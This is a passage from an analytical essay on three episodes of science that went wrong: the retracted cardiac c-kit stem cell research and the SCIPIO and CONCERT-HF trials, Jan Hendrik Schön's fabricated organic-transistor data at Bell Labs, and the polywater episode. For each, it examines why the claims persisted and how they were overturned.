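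The more serious reply came four years later, when *Kitcre knock-in mice fail to fate-map cardiac stem cells* (2018) argued that Molkentin's mice, and those in two similar studies, could not trace the cells at all. An inserted Cre gene marks only cells that switch on c-kit strongly enough, and inserting it can disable one copy of the c-kit gene. Either problem could make tracing miss real stem cells, and all three studies could have the same flaw because they shared a design. But this objection is not evidence that the cells exist. Cai and Molkentin (2017), in *The Elusive Progenitor Cell in Cardiac Regeneration*, pointed out that adult human hearts do not regenerate after injury, which is hard to explain if they contain a useful supply of stem cells.

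Molkentin's experiment tracked cells living naturally in the heart, while doctors were injecting large numbers of cells grown in culture. He acknowledged that the injected cells might behave differently.

### SCIPIO and CONCERT-HF

By 2014 patients had received the heart's supposed stem cells in a trial called SCIPIO. DAIC (2011), a cardiology trade publication, described it as a collaboration between Anversa's laboratory and a team under Roberto Bolli at the University of Louisville. The patients' hearts pumped weakly after a heart attack, and the researchers planned to regenerate the dead muscle with stem cells from the patients' own hearts, which Anversa's laboratory prepared.

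The first stage of the SCIPIO trial treated 16 patients. In November 2011 Anversa and Bolli reported that heart function had improved and scars had shrunk, and Bolli called the findings possibly the "biggest revolution in cardiovascular medicine in my lifetime." *The Lancet* published an expression of concern about the trial in 2014, but a University of Louisville publication still called the trial a landmark in 2016. The journal retracted the paper in 2019 because it could not consider the work of Anversa's laboratory reliable, though it found that Bolli's team had relied on that work in good faith. The trial depended on Anversa's laboratory for its rationale and its material, so readers can't be sure what the patients received.

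CONCERT-HF was larger and much better designed. It enrolled 125 people with heart failure caused by blocked arteries and randomly assigned them to four groups. According to the review *Regenerating Damaged Myocardium*, doctors injected the heart wall with 5 million c-kit cells, 150 million mesenchymal cells (a different type, from bone marrow), both, or a cell-free placebo. The cells came from the patients themselves. Neither patients nor doctors knew who had received which treatment.

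In October 2018 Harvard and Brigham said that 31 papers from Anversa's laboratory should be retracted. Outside researchers called for a halt to the CONCERT-HF trial, and later that month the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), paused it. BioCentury's *NIH pauses stem cell trial* (2018) reported the institute's explanation that the calls for retraction had "raised concerns about the scientific foundations of the trial." The institute asked the trial's safety board for a review, though the board had not reported any danger to participants. The trial had enrolled 125 of a planned 144 patients, and the published results cover 125.

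The NHLBI maintained that the trial's rationale came largely from animal studies by groups other than Anversa's, according to KFF Health News' *Calls For Medical Paper Retractions Prompt NIH To Pause Experimental Stem Cell*. Those studies could justify testing whether the injections helped, but it is hard to see why anyone would have chosen c-kit cells from the heart if Anversa's group had not presented them as stem cells.

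The NIH confirmed to Reuters that participants did not learn of SCIPIO's problems until December 2018, more than four years after the *Lancet* notice, so they could not weigh those problems for themselves before then. One patient had died in 2016 of a perforated heart during preparations for the trial.

The results showed no sign of regeneration. Heart volumes, scar size, physical capacity and ejection fraction (the share of blood that the main chamber pumps out with each beat) did not differ significantly between the groups. The ejection fraction averaged about 29 percent at the start, and after six months the treated groups differed from placebo by between −0.1 and 1.4 percentage points.

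Two other outcomes looked better. Major cardiac events related to heart failure affected 28 percent of the placebo group but 6.5 percent of patients given c-kit cells alone. Patients given mesenchymal cells, with or without c-kit cells, reported a better quality of life.

With about 31 patients in each group, the difference in events was roughly nine patients versus two. The statistical evidence was weak (p = 0.043), and no single type of event differed significantly. The trial also compared three treatments with placebo on at least six outcomes. Even if no treatment worked, those 18 or more comparisons would produce about one "significant" difference on average. The fall in events might justify a larger trial, but it doesn't show that the treatment works.

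### The claim that the cells help without becoming muscle

Supporters of c-kit therapy now mostly accept that the injected cells do not turn into muscle. They argue that the cells have a paracrine effect, releasing substances that help nearby tissue survive, reduce scarring or encourage new blood vessels. According to the 2021 review *Basic and Translational Research in Cardiac Repair and Regeneration*, at least 50 animal studies from 26 independent groups had found that c-kit cells improve heart function. These groups were not involved in the misconduct in Anversa's laboratory, and their results need an explanation.

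In 2005, Kajstura and colleagues in Anversa's group had looked for a paracrine effect and reported that it was absent. They counted dividing muscle cells and small blood vessels in the surviving tissue, found no difference between treated and untreated mice, and argued that only new muscle could explain the better pumping. The paracrine account, offered as a new reason for the same treatment, therefore contradicted the discoverers' own measurements.

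In *An acute immune response underlies the benefit of cardiac stem cell therapy* (2019, in print January 2020), Vagnozzi, Maillet and colleagues offered a different explanation for the benefit. The study, also from Molkentin's laboratory, tested marrow cells and c-kit heart cells in mice after a heart attack. Both modestly improved heart function, but so did dead cells and zymosan, a substance that provokes inflammation without any infection. None of the injections made heart muscle cells multiply. Immune cells called macrophages gathered at the injury and changed how the scar formed, which improved the mechanical properties of the damaged area. The benefit disappeared when the team suppressed the immune response with the drug cyclosporine or removed the macrophages.

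The experiment shows why 50 positive animal studies may reveal little about stem cells. If a study compares injected cells with plain fluid, any material that provokes the right inflammation will look like a successful therapy. CONCERT-HF also used a cell-free placebo, so even a clear benefit would not have shown that the treatment required stem cells or living cells.

The result comes from mice, and nobody has shown that inflammation explains what happened to the patients in CONCERT-HF. According to The Scientist's *Activation of the Immune System Underlies Cardiac Cell Therapies*, some researchers took the result as support for cell therapy because the treatment finally had a mechanism. That is fair if the aim is to help patients by any means. But if zymosan works as well as cells, there is little reason to cut tissue from a sick person's heart and grow cells from it.

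### What the program cost

Harvard and Brigham never published the list of 31 papers. Reuters could confirm 19 retractions by 2022. Two American Heart Association journals had issued 13 of these in a single day, as Retraction Watch's *Anversa cardiac stem cell lab earns 13 retractions* (2018) described. The notices gave little detail about what was wrong.

The 2001 paper that began the program was not among the 19. *Nature* told Reuters that Harvard and Brigham had never contacted it about that paper. It therefore remained in the literature, with no public finding on whether its result was fabricated or came from misread slides. Anversa maintains that his research was valid and has blamed a deputy for any fabrication.

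In 2017 Brigham and its parent company agreed to pay $10 million to settle allegations that the laboratory had obtained NIH grants by fraud. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts listed manipulated microscope images, false carbon-14 ages for cells, and cells that the laboratory had wrongly characterized as cardiac stem cells in its announcement, *Partners Healthcare and Brigham and Women’s Hospital Agree to Pay $10 Million*. The hospital had reported the matter itself, and it repaid about a quarter of what the laboratory had received for this research since 2008.

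Reuters' *The Anversa lab's legacy* gives the largest figure, an estimate that the NIH had spent at least $588 million since 2001 on research into whether adult stem cells can regenerate or heal damaged human hearts. This total covers a whole field, including research on mesenchymal cells and projects by people who never worked with Anversa. Anversa received $45 million of it as a solo investigator. One study Reuters discussed injects adult stem cells into infants' hearts, and the NIH said that trial did not rely on his work.

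Only part of the $588 million must have depended on c-kit cells becoming muscle, and nobody has worked out how much. The more than $249 million that came after March 2013 is harder to excuse, because the government already knew of the allegations by then.

Reuters counted at least 5,000 people worldwide, including babies, in adult stem cell studies of the heart. That figure covers the whole field, including privately funded studies.

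### Why the program outlived its evidence

Anversa had unusual power over his field. "For ten years, he ran everything," Molkentin told Retraction Watch. Anversa sat on an NIH grant review panel. Two researchers who had worked with him also served on panels that funded this kind of work, Bolli on six and Mark Sussman on eight. Bolli was also editor-in-chief of *Circulation Research* from 2009 to 2019, and Joseph Loscalzo, another collaborator, edited *Circulation* from 2004 to 2016. The two journals published more than 300 pieces that cited Anversa's work. NIH rules barred panel members from judging their own or their collaborators' applications, and Reuters did not report that anyone broke them. But when most reviewers in a small field believe the same thing, they can keep funding research based on it without breaking any rules.

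In 2009, when Harvard was considering Anversa for a professorship, Murry warned the university that it would be lending its name to controversial work and to "the clinical trials that it generates." Jeffrey Flier, then dean of the medical school, said he had heard from more admirers than critics.

Scientists in the laboratory were growing suspicious by the summer of 2011, before Anversa and Bolli presented the SCIPIO results. Nathan Tucker, a biologist there, recalled that he and others often found no c-kit cells in heart tissue, but a colleague would repeat the work the next day and find plenty. Eight researchers took their concerns to Brigham officials in November 2012. The investigation lasted almost six years and was confidential, so doctors kept enrolling patients in CONCERT-HF while it continued.

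Politics also helped heart stem cells reach patients. Opponents of abortion objected to research on embryonic stem cells, and in August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for it and described adult stem cells as a promising alternative. The American Heart Association refused to fund embryonic stem cell research and embraced Anversa's idea. The Vatican promoted adult stem cells at its scientific conferences.

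The early move to patients may have mattered most, because the trials were then used as evidence in a dispute that should have been settled before they began. When Kajstura and colleagues answered their critics in 2005, they cited nine completed clinical trials, eight of them positive, and said these were difficult to reconcile with the negative mouse studies. Yet in the same paper they conceded that nobody could show regeneration in patients without taking heart tissue, and they listed other possible reasons for the patients' improvement. Better pumping after an injection therefore could not show whether marrow cells had become muscle.

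Strauer's trials, the earliest, also proved unreliable. In 2013 a group reviewed 48 papers from his laboratory and reported about 200 serious discrepancies. His university found evidence of misconduct the following year.

Steven Houser, a former president of the American Heart Association, told Reuters that careful science, not the discovery of fabrication, had ended the cardiac stem cell hypothesis. The dates partly support him, since Molkentin's tracing study appeared four years before Harvard and Brigham announced their findings. But the CONCERT-HF trial went ahead despite that study, until the calls for retraction temporarily halted it.

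Joshua Hare directs a stem cell institute at the University of Miami and has a company seeking approval for the infant therapy. In 2022 he still thought that nobody had run a large enough study, and asked, "Why would we give up after so many years and investment?"

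## Why did other laboratories chase Schön's fabricated devices?

Jan Hendrik Schön worked at Bell Labs in New Jersey, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lucent. Between 2000 and 2002 he reported a series of spectacular electrical effects in organic materials, which consist of carbon-based molecules. Unlike Anversa's critics, who could inject the same type of cell into the same type of mouse, physicists who tried to repeat Schön's most famous experiments could not build the device, because it needed an insulating film several times stronger than any they could make. Schön had made up the data, but many of the physicists who failed to see the effects blamed their own films, crystals or inexperience.

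### The claims and the film behind them

A field-effect transistor is a switch in which current runs along the surface of a semiconductor from one electrode to another. A thin insulating layer separates this surface from a third electrode, the gate. The gate's voltage controls how much charge gathers at the surface and so how much current flows.

Enough charge at the surface of a poor conductor might turn it into a superconductor, which carries current without resistance. In April 2000 Schön and his co-authors claimed to have done this with crystals of carbon-60, a ball-shaped molecule. That summer they reported a laser made from an organic crystal, and in March 2001 they reported superconductivity in polythiophene, a plastic. That October they described a transistor built from a layer one molecule thick. *Field-effect modulation of the conductance of single molecules* (2001), published in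 December, claimed that the transistor still worked when only a few molecules in the layer could conduct.

The superconductivity claims depended on the insulator. If the insulator has relative permittivity κ and breaks down at an electric field E, the gate can gather at most

n = κε₀E / e

charges per unit of area, where ε₀ is the permittivity of empty space and e is the charge of an electron. Douglas Natelson, who was a young researcher at Bell Labs while Schön was making his name there, worked through the numbers in *Looking back on the Schön affair* (Natelson, 2018). Silicon dioxide, with κ = 3.9 and a breakdown field of about a billion volts per meter, allows roughly 2 × 10¹³ charges per square centimeter. Schön claimed more than ten times as many, using aluminum oxide. Its κ of about 9 accounts for only a little over a factor of two. The rest had to come from a film that withstood a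 far stronger field than anyone had reported for aluminum oxide.

Schön said he made these films at the University of Konstanz in Germany, where he had done his doctorate. He used a sputtering machine, which builds up a thin layer by knocking atoms off a block of material.

### What the followers did

Natelson left for Rice University in August 2000 and avoided the subject because it seemed to require two breakthroughs, the perfect crystals and the film. He changed his mind after the polythiophene paper because he could buy the polymer. In May 2001 he wrote to Schön and to Bertram Batlogg, the senior physicist on much of the work, to ask how they made the film. Schön sent friendly technical advice. Batlogg suggested waiting for their paper on the films, but the paper never appeared.

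Natelson and his student Behrang Hamadani built polymer transistors on ordinary silicon dioxide while Natelson looked for a better insulator. The mobility of the charge, a measure of how easily it moves, varied by a factor of about 1,000 from one attempt to the next. When Natelson presented this work at a conference in March 2002, Batlogg told him that he was making good progress and would succeed soon. Natelson then heard that a colleague had come close to matching the film, and asked for samples. The colleague wanted permission from a prize-winning professor who was already receiving samples, and the professor refused. The colleague turned out to be mistaken about the film.

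At Los Alamos National Laboratory, Arthur Ramirez had built a research program inspired by the Bell Labs findings, Peter Weiss of Science News reported. His group had some encouragement from its own experiments. By mid-2002, it had used a gate to lower the resistance of a carbon-60 crystal to a value consistent with a metal, and it hoped to reach superconductivity next, according to Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* (2002). A theoretical paper, *Effects of gating and contact geometry on current through conjugated molecules*, also treated Schön's one-molecule-thick transistors as real devices and discussed which molecules the gate should have affected.

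Estimates of the effort differ widely. The Institute of Physics' *Lessons from Schon* (2009), an introduction to extracts from the journalist Eugenie Samuel Reich's book *Plastic Fantastic*, said that scientists in at least a dozen laboratories had wasted millions of dollars of US government money. Reich wrote of would-be replicators in "dozens of labs." Salon's *Big trouble in the world of "Big Physics"* (2002), written just before the investigation ended, put the figures at 100 groups and tens of millions of dollars. None of these accounts explains its method of counting, and a group "working on" the results might have lost anywhere from two weeks to two years.

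Much of this effort went into direct replication, unlike most of the work on heart stem cells. A laboratory that wanted to study superconductivity in plastic first needed a plastic that superconducted, so it had to replicate the result before it could extend it. The physicists therefore found out quickly that they could not reproduce the results, but they did not conclude that the results were false.

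### Why they blamed themselves

Physics World's *Bell Labs in the spotlight* reported that the community took the fact that few groups could reproduce the work "as evidence" of the quality of the crystals, Schön's ingenuity and Batlogg's experience. This was the experimenter's regress working in Schön's favor, since each failure elsewhere made him look more skilled. Ramirez had once credited him with "magic hands."

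When a replication failed, everyone could reasonably blame the same auxiliary assumption, in Duhem's sense, that the film could withstand the necessary electric field. Ramirez's films broke down at about 15 million volts per centimeter, while superconductivity was thought to need as much as 80 million, so his failure to see it was not evidence that it didn't exist. But several of the other reported effects needed no extreme field, and Natelson recalls that nobody had reproduced those by March 2002 either. Those failures should have been given more weight.

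Reputation was also a large part of why other laboratories trusted the results. Richard Greene of the University of Maryland told Salon that people accepted the work partly because Batlogg and Bell Labs stood behind it. Christian Kloc, who supplied the crystals, grew some of the best in the world. Newcomers also had reason to doubt themselves. *September 2002* (Garisto, 2022) quotes Natelson's memory of what he thought about his own devices: "I'm a neophyte at this." When he did have specific objections, he told a theorist at Bell Labs that the one-molecule-thick transistor made no sense, because its gate should not have been able to control the current and the gold electrodes should have touched through the layer and short-circuited it. The theorist was unconcerned, a reaction Natelson came to call the "But he's a genius" phenomenon.

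Other claims seemed believable because they agreed with theory or extended known results. Chemists had made carbon-60 superconduct in 1991 by adding metal atoms that donate electrons, so doing the same with a gate looked like a natural next step. Schön also shaped his data to match established predictions, according to American Scientist's review of *Plastic Fantastic* (2009). When referees asked whether he had checked for a particular effect, they unknowingly told him what a convincing paper should contain, and he supplied it. The close agreement with theory eventually raised suspicion, because real measurements scatter. Lydia Sohn, a physicist at Princeton, thought the data "were what you'd expect theoretically, not experimentally."

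Researchers also had little time to examine any one claim. Sarachik (2009), in her review of Reich's *Plastic Fantastic*, wrote that Schön answered difficult questions by announcing something even more dramatic. He published 45 papers in 2001, or one every eight days. *Science* published his papers more than 25 percent faster than its average, and Reich found that the journal had accepted at least one of them on a single referee's report, against its written policy.

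Schön's colleagues had hardly more time than outsiders to examine his claims. Some of the world's experts on the quantum Hall effect, a delicate behavior of electrons in a magnetic field, worked at Bell Labs. Natelson says that only when the paper came out did they learn Schön had supposedly found the effect in an organic crystal. Batlogg had moved to Zurich by September 2000, Lucent's finances were collapsing, and Schön had three successive managers within a few months in 2001.

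### How identical noise ended it

Bell Labs managers heard about problems in Schön's work in the autumn of 2001 but attributed them to sloppiness and poor records. The decisive evidence came from two physicists, Julia Hsu and Lynn Loo, who found duplicated data by accident. They wanted to patent a gentler way of making electrical contact with molecules and were using one of Schön's papers to show how new their method was.

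In April 2002 Bell Labs researchers alerted Sohn, who examined the papers with Paul McEuen of Cornell University. Two papers on transistors made from different molecular layers contained curves with the same noise, down to each small wiggle. McEuen then found the same wiggles at one end of a curve in a third paper, about a crystal of another substance. He and Sohn found more matches and soon suspected six papers.

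Noise is the small, random scatter that heat, electrical disturbance and imperfect instruments add to a measurement. Two good transistors can produce curves of the same general shape, but their noise should differ, as should the noise in two measurements of the same transistor. If noise is equally likely to push each reading above or below the smooth trend, independently of the other readings, the chance that two separate measurements deviate in the same direction at all 50 points in a stretch is 1 in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. Real noise also varies in size, which makes an exact match even less likely. A faulty instrument can leave the same bump in many curves, but the noise on top of it would still differ.

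Matching noise shows that two curves came from one set of numbers. It doesn't show whether anyone measured those numbers, or whether the duplication was deliberate. Schön said he had mixed up his figures, and he sent *Science* a replacement. A mix-up could explain one duplicate, but probably not matches across six papers. It also fits poorly with the third paper, where only the high-voltage end of the curve matched, because a misplaced graph should match along the whole curve.

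McEuen needed only the published graphs, not crystals or film. Unlike a failed replication, this kind of check can't be blamed on the critic's lack of skill. Matthew Schrag used the same reasoning 20 years later on the bands in Lesné's blots.

### What the Beasley committee found

Bell Labs appointed five scientists, led by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University, to investigate. Their *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) examined 24 allegations, after outsiders and colleagues had raised doubts about 25 papers with 20 co-authors. The committee found misconduct in 16 cases. It called six others troubling but not proven, and saw no clear connection between the remaining two and any publication.

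The polythiophene paper contained one of the worst examples. It showed how the plastic's resistance changed with temperature at four levels of charge, with superconductivity at the highest. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) reported that the committee had examined the data behind the plot and found that the second-highest curve, divided by 3.96, matched the highest except at one point below the temperature where superconductivity supposedly began. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying a curve by a constant moves it up without changing its shape, so the two could pass for separate measurements. Natelson had been working from this paper for about a year and was embarrassed that he hadn't noticed.

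The committee also doubted an unpublished but widely circulated paper on the film. Other laboratories had studied the paper closely, hoping to reproduce the film. The breakdown voltages it reported followed a perfect bell curve. The committee expected a different shape, and such precision would have taken about 5,000 measurements. In a paper on carbon-60, Schön had replaced much of a resistance curve with the output of an equation, and he told the committee that "a smoother curve would look much better."

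Schön admitted mistakes but insisted that he had observed the effects. The committee could not test this claim directly. He had deleted almost all his raw data and kept no proper laboratory records. No working devices survived, and the Konstanz machine no longer produced films of the required strength. No one else had witnessed any of the most important results.

Beasley and colleagues cleared the co-authors of misconduct but found it harder to judge whether they had been careful enough, because there was no accepted standard for how closely scientists should check a collaborator's work. They concluded that the co-authors had mostly met their responsibilities but left one case open, which Physics Today identified as Batlogg's. They asked whether he should have demanded exceptional proof for such extraordinary results, and it is hard to see why he shouldn't have. Kloc supplied crystals to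 groups around the world and couldn't watch every measurement, but Batlogg presented the results at major conferences, and Arthur Hebard of the University of Florida noted that he never went to Konstanz to watch Schön work.

Two failed replications of the one-molecule-thick transistor appeared in *Nano Letters* after Bell Labs fired Schön in September 2002. They were useful, but the question had already been settled. A group at IBM published online on December 19, and one at Delft University of Technology followed about three weeks later, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Another nail in Schon's research coffin* (2003). The Delft paper, *Absence of strong gate effects in electrical measurements on phenylene-based conjugated molecules* (2003), reported tests of five types of molecule. Two types gave only short circuits, much as Natelson had predicted. Some devices made with a third type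 responded weakly to the gate, and those made with the other two did not respond.

### What it cost and what survived

The formal steps to undo the fraud were fairly simple because Schön's name was on every suspect paper. Bell Labs wrote to eight journals but left the retractions to the co-authors. Reich, quoted in *The rise and fall of a physics fraudster* (2009), counted 21 withdrawn papers. Bell Labs also dropped six US patent applications and the matching ones abroad, and Schön lost his doctorate.

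Sarachik thought the fraud was especially devastating for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, who lost time at a crucial stage in their careers. Some junior professors had tied their hopes of tenure to Schön's results. Natelson's student was luckier, because he and Natelson had measured how charge enters a polymer from a metal contact, and those measurements did not depend on Schön's claims. A group that had spent the same year trying to strengthen aluminum oxide films might have had much less to publish.

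Research on organic transistors continued. Physicists later made very pure organic crystals in which charge moves more easily as the temperature falls, a real behavior that Schön had claimed to see. They have not found superconductivity or the quantum Hall effect in those crystals. Others reached charge densities like those he fabricated by replacing the solid insulator with an ionic liquid, a salt that is liquid at the temperature of the experiment. They used this method to produce superconductivity in copper oxides and some very thin materials.

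In 2008 Philips built a working transistor from a layer one molecule thick, according to Nanowerk (2009). Its molecules stand upright, and charge moves sideways by jumping from one to the next. Schön claimed that the current in his device passed through the layer from a gold electrode below to another above, so the Philips device does not confirm his claim. Sarachik relays Reich's warning that if genuine experiments confirm a false claim before anyone exposes it, the person who invented the data may get credit for the discovery.

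## How did contaminated water become a research field?

Many of the chemists who tried to make polywater succeeded, whereas nobody could build Schön's devices. These chemists followed the Soviet discoverers' instructions, found a thick liquid in their glass tubes and confirmed its strange properties. Nobody had invented data, but the supposed new form of water was ordinary water containing impurities.

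### The liquid in the capillaries

In 1962 Nikolai Fedyakin, a chemist in the Soviet city of Kostroma, reported that a second, denser column of liquid had grown inside sealed glass capillary tubes about as thin as a hair. Boris Deryagin, a prominent physical chemist in Moscow, soon took over the work.

Rousseau (1992), in *Case Studies in Pathological Science*, described the usual method. Chemists put freshly drawn capillaries in a chamber and kept the water vapor slightly below saturation, the point at which ordinary water condenses. Liquid still appeared in some of the tubes after a few days. When they let the ordinary water evaporate, it left a thick residue that froze into a glassy solid at about −50°C and boiled at about 300°C. Deryagin's group measured densities of up to 1.35 grams per cubic centimeter, against 1 for ordinary water.

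Deryagin had reasons to think this was pure water. He had grown it in very clean equipment from vapor, which leaves most impurities behind. Quartz barely dissolves in water, and the liquid kept its properties when he distilled it. But *Polywater* (Manning, Adams and colleagues, 1972) pointed out that some compounds of silicon and boron can also be distilled.

The condensation was itself a clue. Deryagin's group concluded that a liquid of lower energy than ordinary water had formed, but dissolved impurities also make vapor condense early. For an ideal solution,

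p = x p₀

where p is the vapor pressure over the solution, p₀ is the vapor pressure over pure water, and x is the share of the particles that are water molecules. If impurities account for 7 particles in every 100, vapor at 93 percent of saturation can condense. One of Deryagin's early experiments used humidity just above that level.

### Why other laboratories saw it too

Brian Pethica, who directed a Unilever laboratory in England, heard Deryagin speak in 1966 and followed his directions. In 1969 his team confirmed the findings in *Nature*. According to Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020), the team guessed that silicates had leached from the glass, but doubted this because Deryagin had used quartz. The most likely explanation was therefore available before most of the research began.

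Manning and colleagues, who worked for the Canadian government, also reproduced the liquid. They washed their glass with chromic acid, distilled water, hydrochloric acid, ethanol and acetone before drawing it into capillaries. The condensate in many tubes still looked liquid at −40°C, as the Soviet papers had reported.

These laboratories agreed because they had all repeated the same steps. Each drew fresh glass capillaries, exposed them to damp air for days and evaporated most of the liquid that condensed inside, which concentrated anything dissolved in it. The method probably also selected the dirtiest tubes. In each of the Canadian experiments, at most 15 percent of the capillaries contained liquid. If impurities made the vapor condense, clean tubes would have stayed dry and chemists would have studied only the contaminated ones.

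The useful experiments changed the procedure for making polywater. In *The spectra of polywater*, Gardiner, Mansfield and Willing (1971) found that none formed when they steamed the apparatus thoroughly. According to Time's *Doubts about Polywater*, the chemist Robert Davis noted that nobody had managed to make it in polyethylene tubes. He thought this was because polyethylene, unlike glass, doesn't trap particles from the air. But polyethylene also contains no silica to leach out, so the failures were evidence against polywater without showing whether the impurities came from the air or the glass.

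Not everyone who copied the Soviet method succeeded. One group found only normal water in 1969, and yields varied greatly between laboratories even when the procedure was simple. A laboratory that found nothing may have had cleaner tubes than the others, but believers could easily blame its failure on poor technique.

### Too little to analyze

Chemists could watch a tiny column of liquid freeze or expand under a microscope, but they needed far more liquid to identify what was dissolved in it. Manning and colleagues obtained larger samples by passing water vapor through porous glass. These samples contained about 0.1 percent solid material, and the solids they tested were 5 to 10 percent silicon. A microgram of the liquid would therefore contain no more than 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ × 0.1 = 10⁻¹⁰ grams of silicon. Few laboratories could detect so little, and Manning's group thought this was largely why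 the research had gone on so long.

Researchers who prepared polywater in porous glass concluded that it was a silica sol, a suspension of very fine silica particles in water. This is good evidence that silica can produce polywater's unusual properties, but silica can dissolve from the enormous surface of porous glass, so their samples may have contained more of it than other researchers' samples did.

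Most of the properties chemists could measure were poor evidence of a new substance, because dissolved salt also makes water denser, lowers its freezing point and raises its boiling point. The infrared spectrum seemed more specific, because molecules absorb infrared light at the frequencies at which their bonds vibrate, and the pattern of absorption helps to identify them. In June 1969 Ellis Lippincott of the University of Maryland, Robert Stromberg of the National Bureau of Standards and two colleagues published in *Science* the spectrum of what they named polywater. Stromberg told Slate that it matched none of about 100,000 substances on file. The team had found only traces of silicon and sodium, so they proposed that the water molecules had joined into a polymer. But a mixture of impurities could also fail to match any single substance on file.

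*Polywater* (Page, Jakobsen and Lippincott, 1970) reported the same spectrum from material made by a new method. This was hardly an independent check because Lippincott was involved, and the new method could still have let in the same impurities.

Lippincott later learned how easily samples could be contaminated. *Anomalous Water and Other Polymeric Materials* (Lippincott, 1971), a report to the US military's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), describes a puzzling spectrum that kept appearing in samples left standing for a week or two. It came from sodium trifluoroacetate, a salt of an acid that his laboratory had last used two years earlier for unrelated work. Traces were still getting into samples despite what had seemed to be every necessary precaution.

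### Structures for a substance that did not exist

Lippincott and his colleagues suggested that the molecules formed flat hexagons, like a honeycomb. Other theorists proposed chains, stars, tetrahedral clusters and twelve-sided cages. All of this work depended entirely on polywater being real.

Quantum-mechanical calculations seemed to support several of the proposed structures. Leland Allen and Peter Kollman calculated in 1970 that a structure of flat rings would be stable. Manning and colleagues applied the same approximate method to Lippincott's six-molecule ring and to a five-molecule ring of their own, and both seemed very stable.

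The Canadians then found out why Lippincott's polywater ring had seemed stable. The ring required unusually long bonds between oxygen and hydrogen, and they had found it more stable by 157 kilocalories per mole than separate water molecules whose bonds were stretched to the same length. But stretching the bonds that far takes about 30 kilocalories per mole for one water molecule, or 180 for six, which is more than the ring seemed to gain. When they compared the ring with six ordinary molecules in an ice-like ring, it was less stable by about 70 kilocalories per mole.

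If polywater was more stable than ordinary water, the world's water should have turned into it long ago, since water and silica have been in contact for millions of years. One physicist feared that this could still happen and wrote to *Nature* that polywater might be the most dangerous material on earth. Theorists could answer the objection by saying that polywater was less stable than ordinary water and formed only with help from a glass surface. But this answer didn't fit Deryagin's claim that polywater had lower energy, or explain why it condensed from vapor too thin to form ordinary water.

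In 1962, Deryagin and Fedyakin reported that acetone, like water, became abnormally thick in capillaries. This result should also have troubled the theorists who later proposed that polywater was a hydrogen-bonded network. Acetone molecules cannot form such networks, so the proposed structures could not explain why acetone thickened. Impurities or reactions at the glass surface could affect either liquid.

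Allen and Kollman withdrew their model in 1971, citing better calculations, a new Soviet measurement of polywater's molecular weight and Lippincott's failure to reproduce part of his own evidence.

### The rise and fall of the literature

*Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature* (Ackermann, 2006) counted 445 publications on polywater between 1962 and 1974, including conference papers and technical reports as well as journal articles.

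| Year | Publications |
|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 |
| 1963 | 0 |
| 1964 | 2 |
| 1965 | 3 |
| 1966 | 8 |
| 1967 | 18 |
| 1968 | 20 |
| 1969 | 55 |
| 1970 | 132 |
| 1971 | 129 |
| 1972 | 56 |
| 1973 | 13 |
| 1974 | 5 |

As many publications appeared in 1969 as in the previous seven years combined. Ackermann, who plotted authors as yearly percentages rather than head counts, found that they entered and left the field at almost the same rate as publication rose and fell. Bennion and Neuton's 1976 study and Franks's history *Polywater* (1981) had already described a similar epidemic pattern. London South Bank University's account of the affair gives a different total, more than 500 papers for the same years.

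These figures measure attention to polywater rather than belief in it, because many of the publications from the peak years, 1970 and 1971, were attacks. The conclusions of those attacks would stand even if polywater did not exist. Manning and colleagues found that most of the articles from the last few months before November 1971 were critical.

In 1969 and 1970, rapid-communication journals published slightly more of the polywater papers than regular journals did. Ackermann suggested that such journals may matter most while a failed field is growing. They would have helped the claim spread, but they published criticism just as quickly. *Science* published both Lippincott's spectrum and Rousseau's main attacks on it.

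### The laser, heavy water and sweat

Denis Rousseau, a young chemist at the University of Southern California, made his own polywater with the physicist Sergio Porto. They planned to study its structure with a laser, but the beam turned the sample into black char. Water doesn't burn, so the sample had to contain something else, probably carbon compounds. They also found sodium, and after Rousseau moved to Bell Labs, chemists there helped him find that some samples contained up to 60 percent sodium, 15 percent chlorine and 15 percent sulfate.

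Polywater's supporters accepted that Rousseau's samples were dirty but insisted that their own were clean. Deryagin had already used this defense in the Soviet Union. When analysts there found fatty substances in 25 of his samples, in amounts comparable to the mass of the polywater, he replied that only those 25 were contaminated.

Rousseau then tested the infrared spectrum, which supporters considered their best evidence. He made polywater from heavy water, in which deuterium, a form of hydrogen with twice the mass, replaces ordinary hydrogen. A bond's vibration frequency is proportional to 1/√μ, where μ = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂) and m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two atoms. For oxygen and ordinary hydrogen, μ is 16 × 1/17, or 0.94, and for oxygen and deuterium, 16 × 2/18, or 1.78. The frequency should therefore fall by about 27 percent, which would move polywater's band from 1,595 cm⁻¹ to roughly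 1,160 cm⁻¹.

The spectrum did not change when Rousseau used heavy water. Supporters could still say that his sample was contaminated, but that would mean contamination had produced the spectrum that was supposed to identify polywater. Tyco Laboratories, which ARPA had paid to mass-produce polywater, also found that heavy water made no difference.

Rousseau's best-known experiment was less conclusive. After a game of handball he wrung out his T-shirt and found that the infrared spectrum of the sweat looked strikingly like polywater's. The comparison, which he published in January 1971, showed that sweat could produce the spectrum, but not that every sample contained sweat. Gardiner and colleagues proposed that the contaminant was a mixture of carbonates and short-chain carboxylates, a family of organic salts, which people could introduce just by handling the capillaries. According to London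 South Bank University's account, some samples contained only silica, and sweat is a very unlikely explanation for the original experiments. Different samples of polywater probably contained different contaminants.

### Why it ended quickly, and what it cost

Lippincott and Stromberg, who had made the field famous, also helped to end it. At a 1970 conference at Lehigh University, both said that impurities had undermined their earlier interpretation. Lippincott's 1971 report listed six serious problems with that interpretation and called a polymer of water extremely unlikely. Deryagin took longer to change his mind. Physics Today's *Anomalous water* (1973) reported that he had agreed with his opponents after his own group used an electron probe and found silicon or other impurities in even the cleanest samples.

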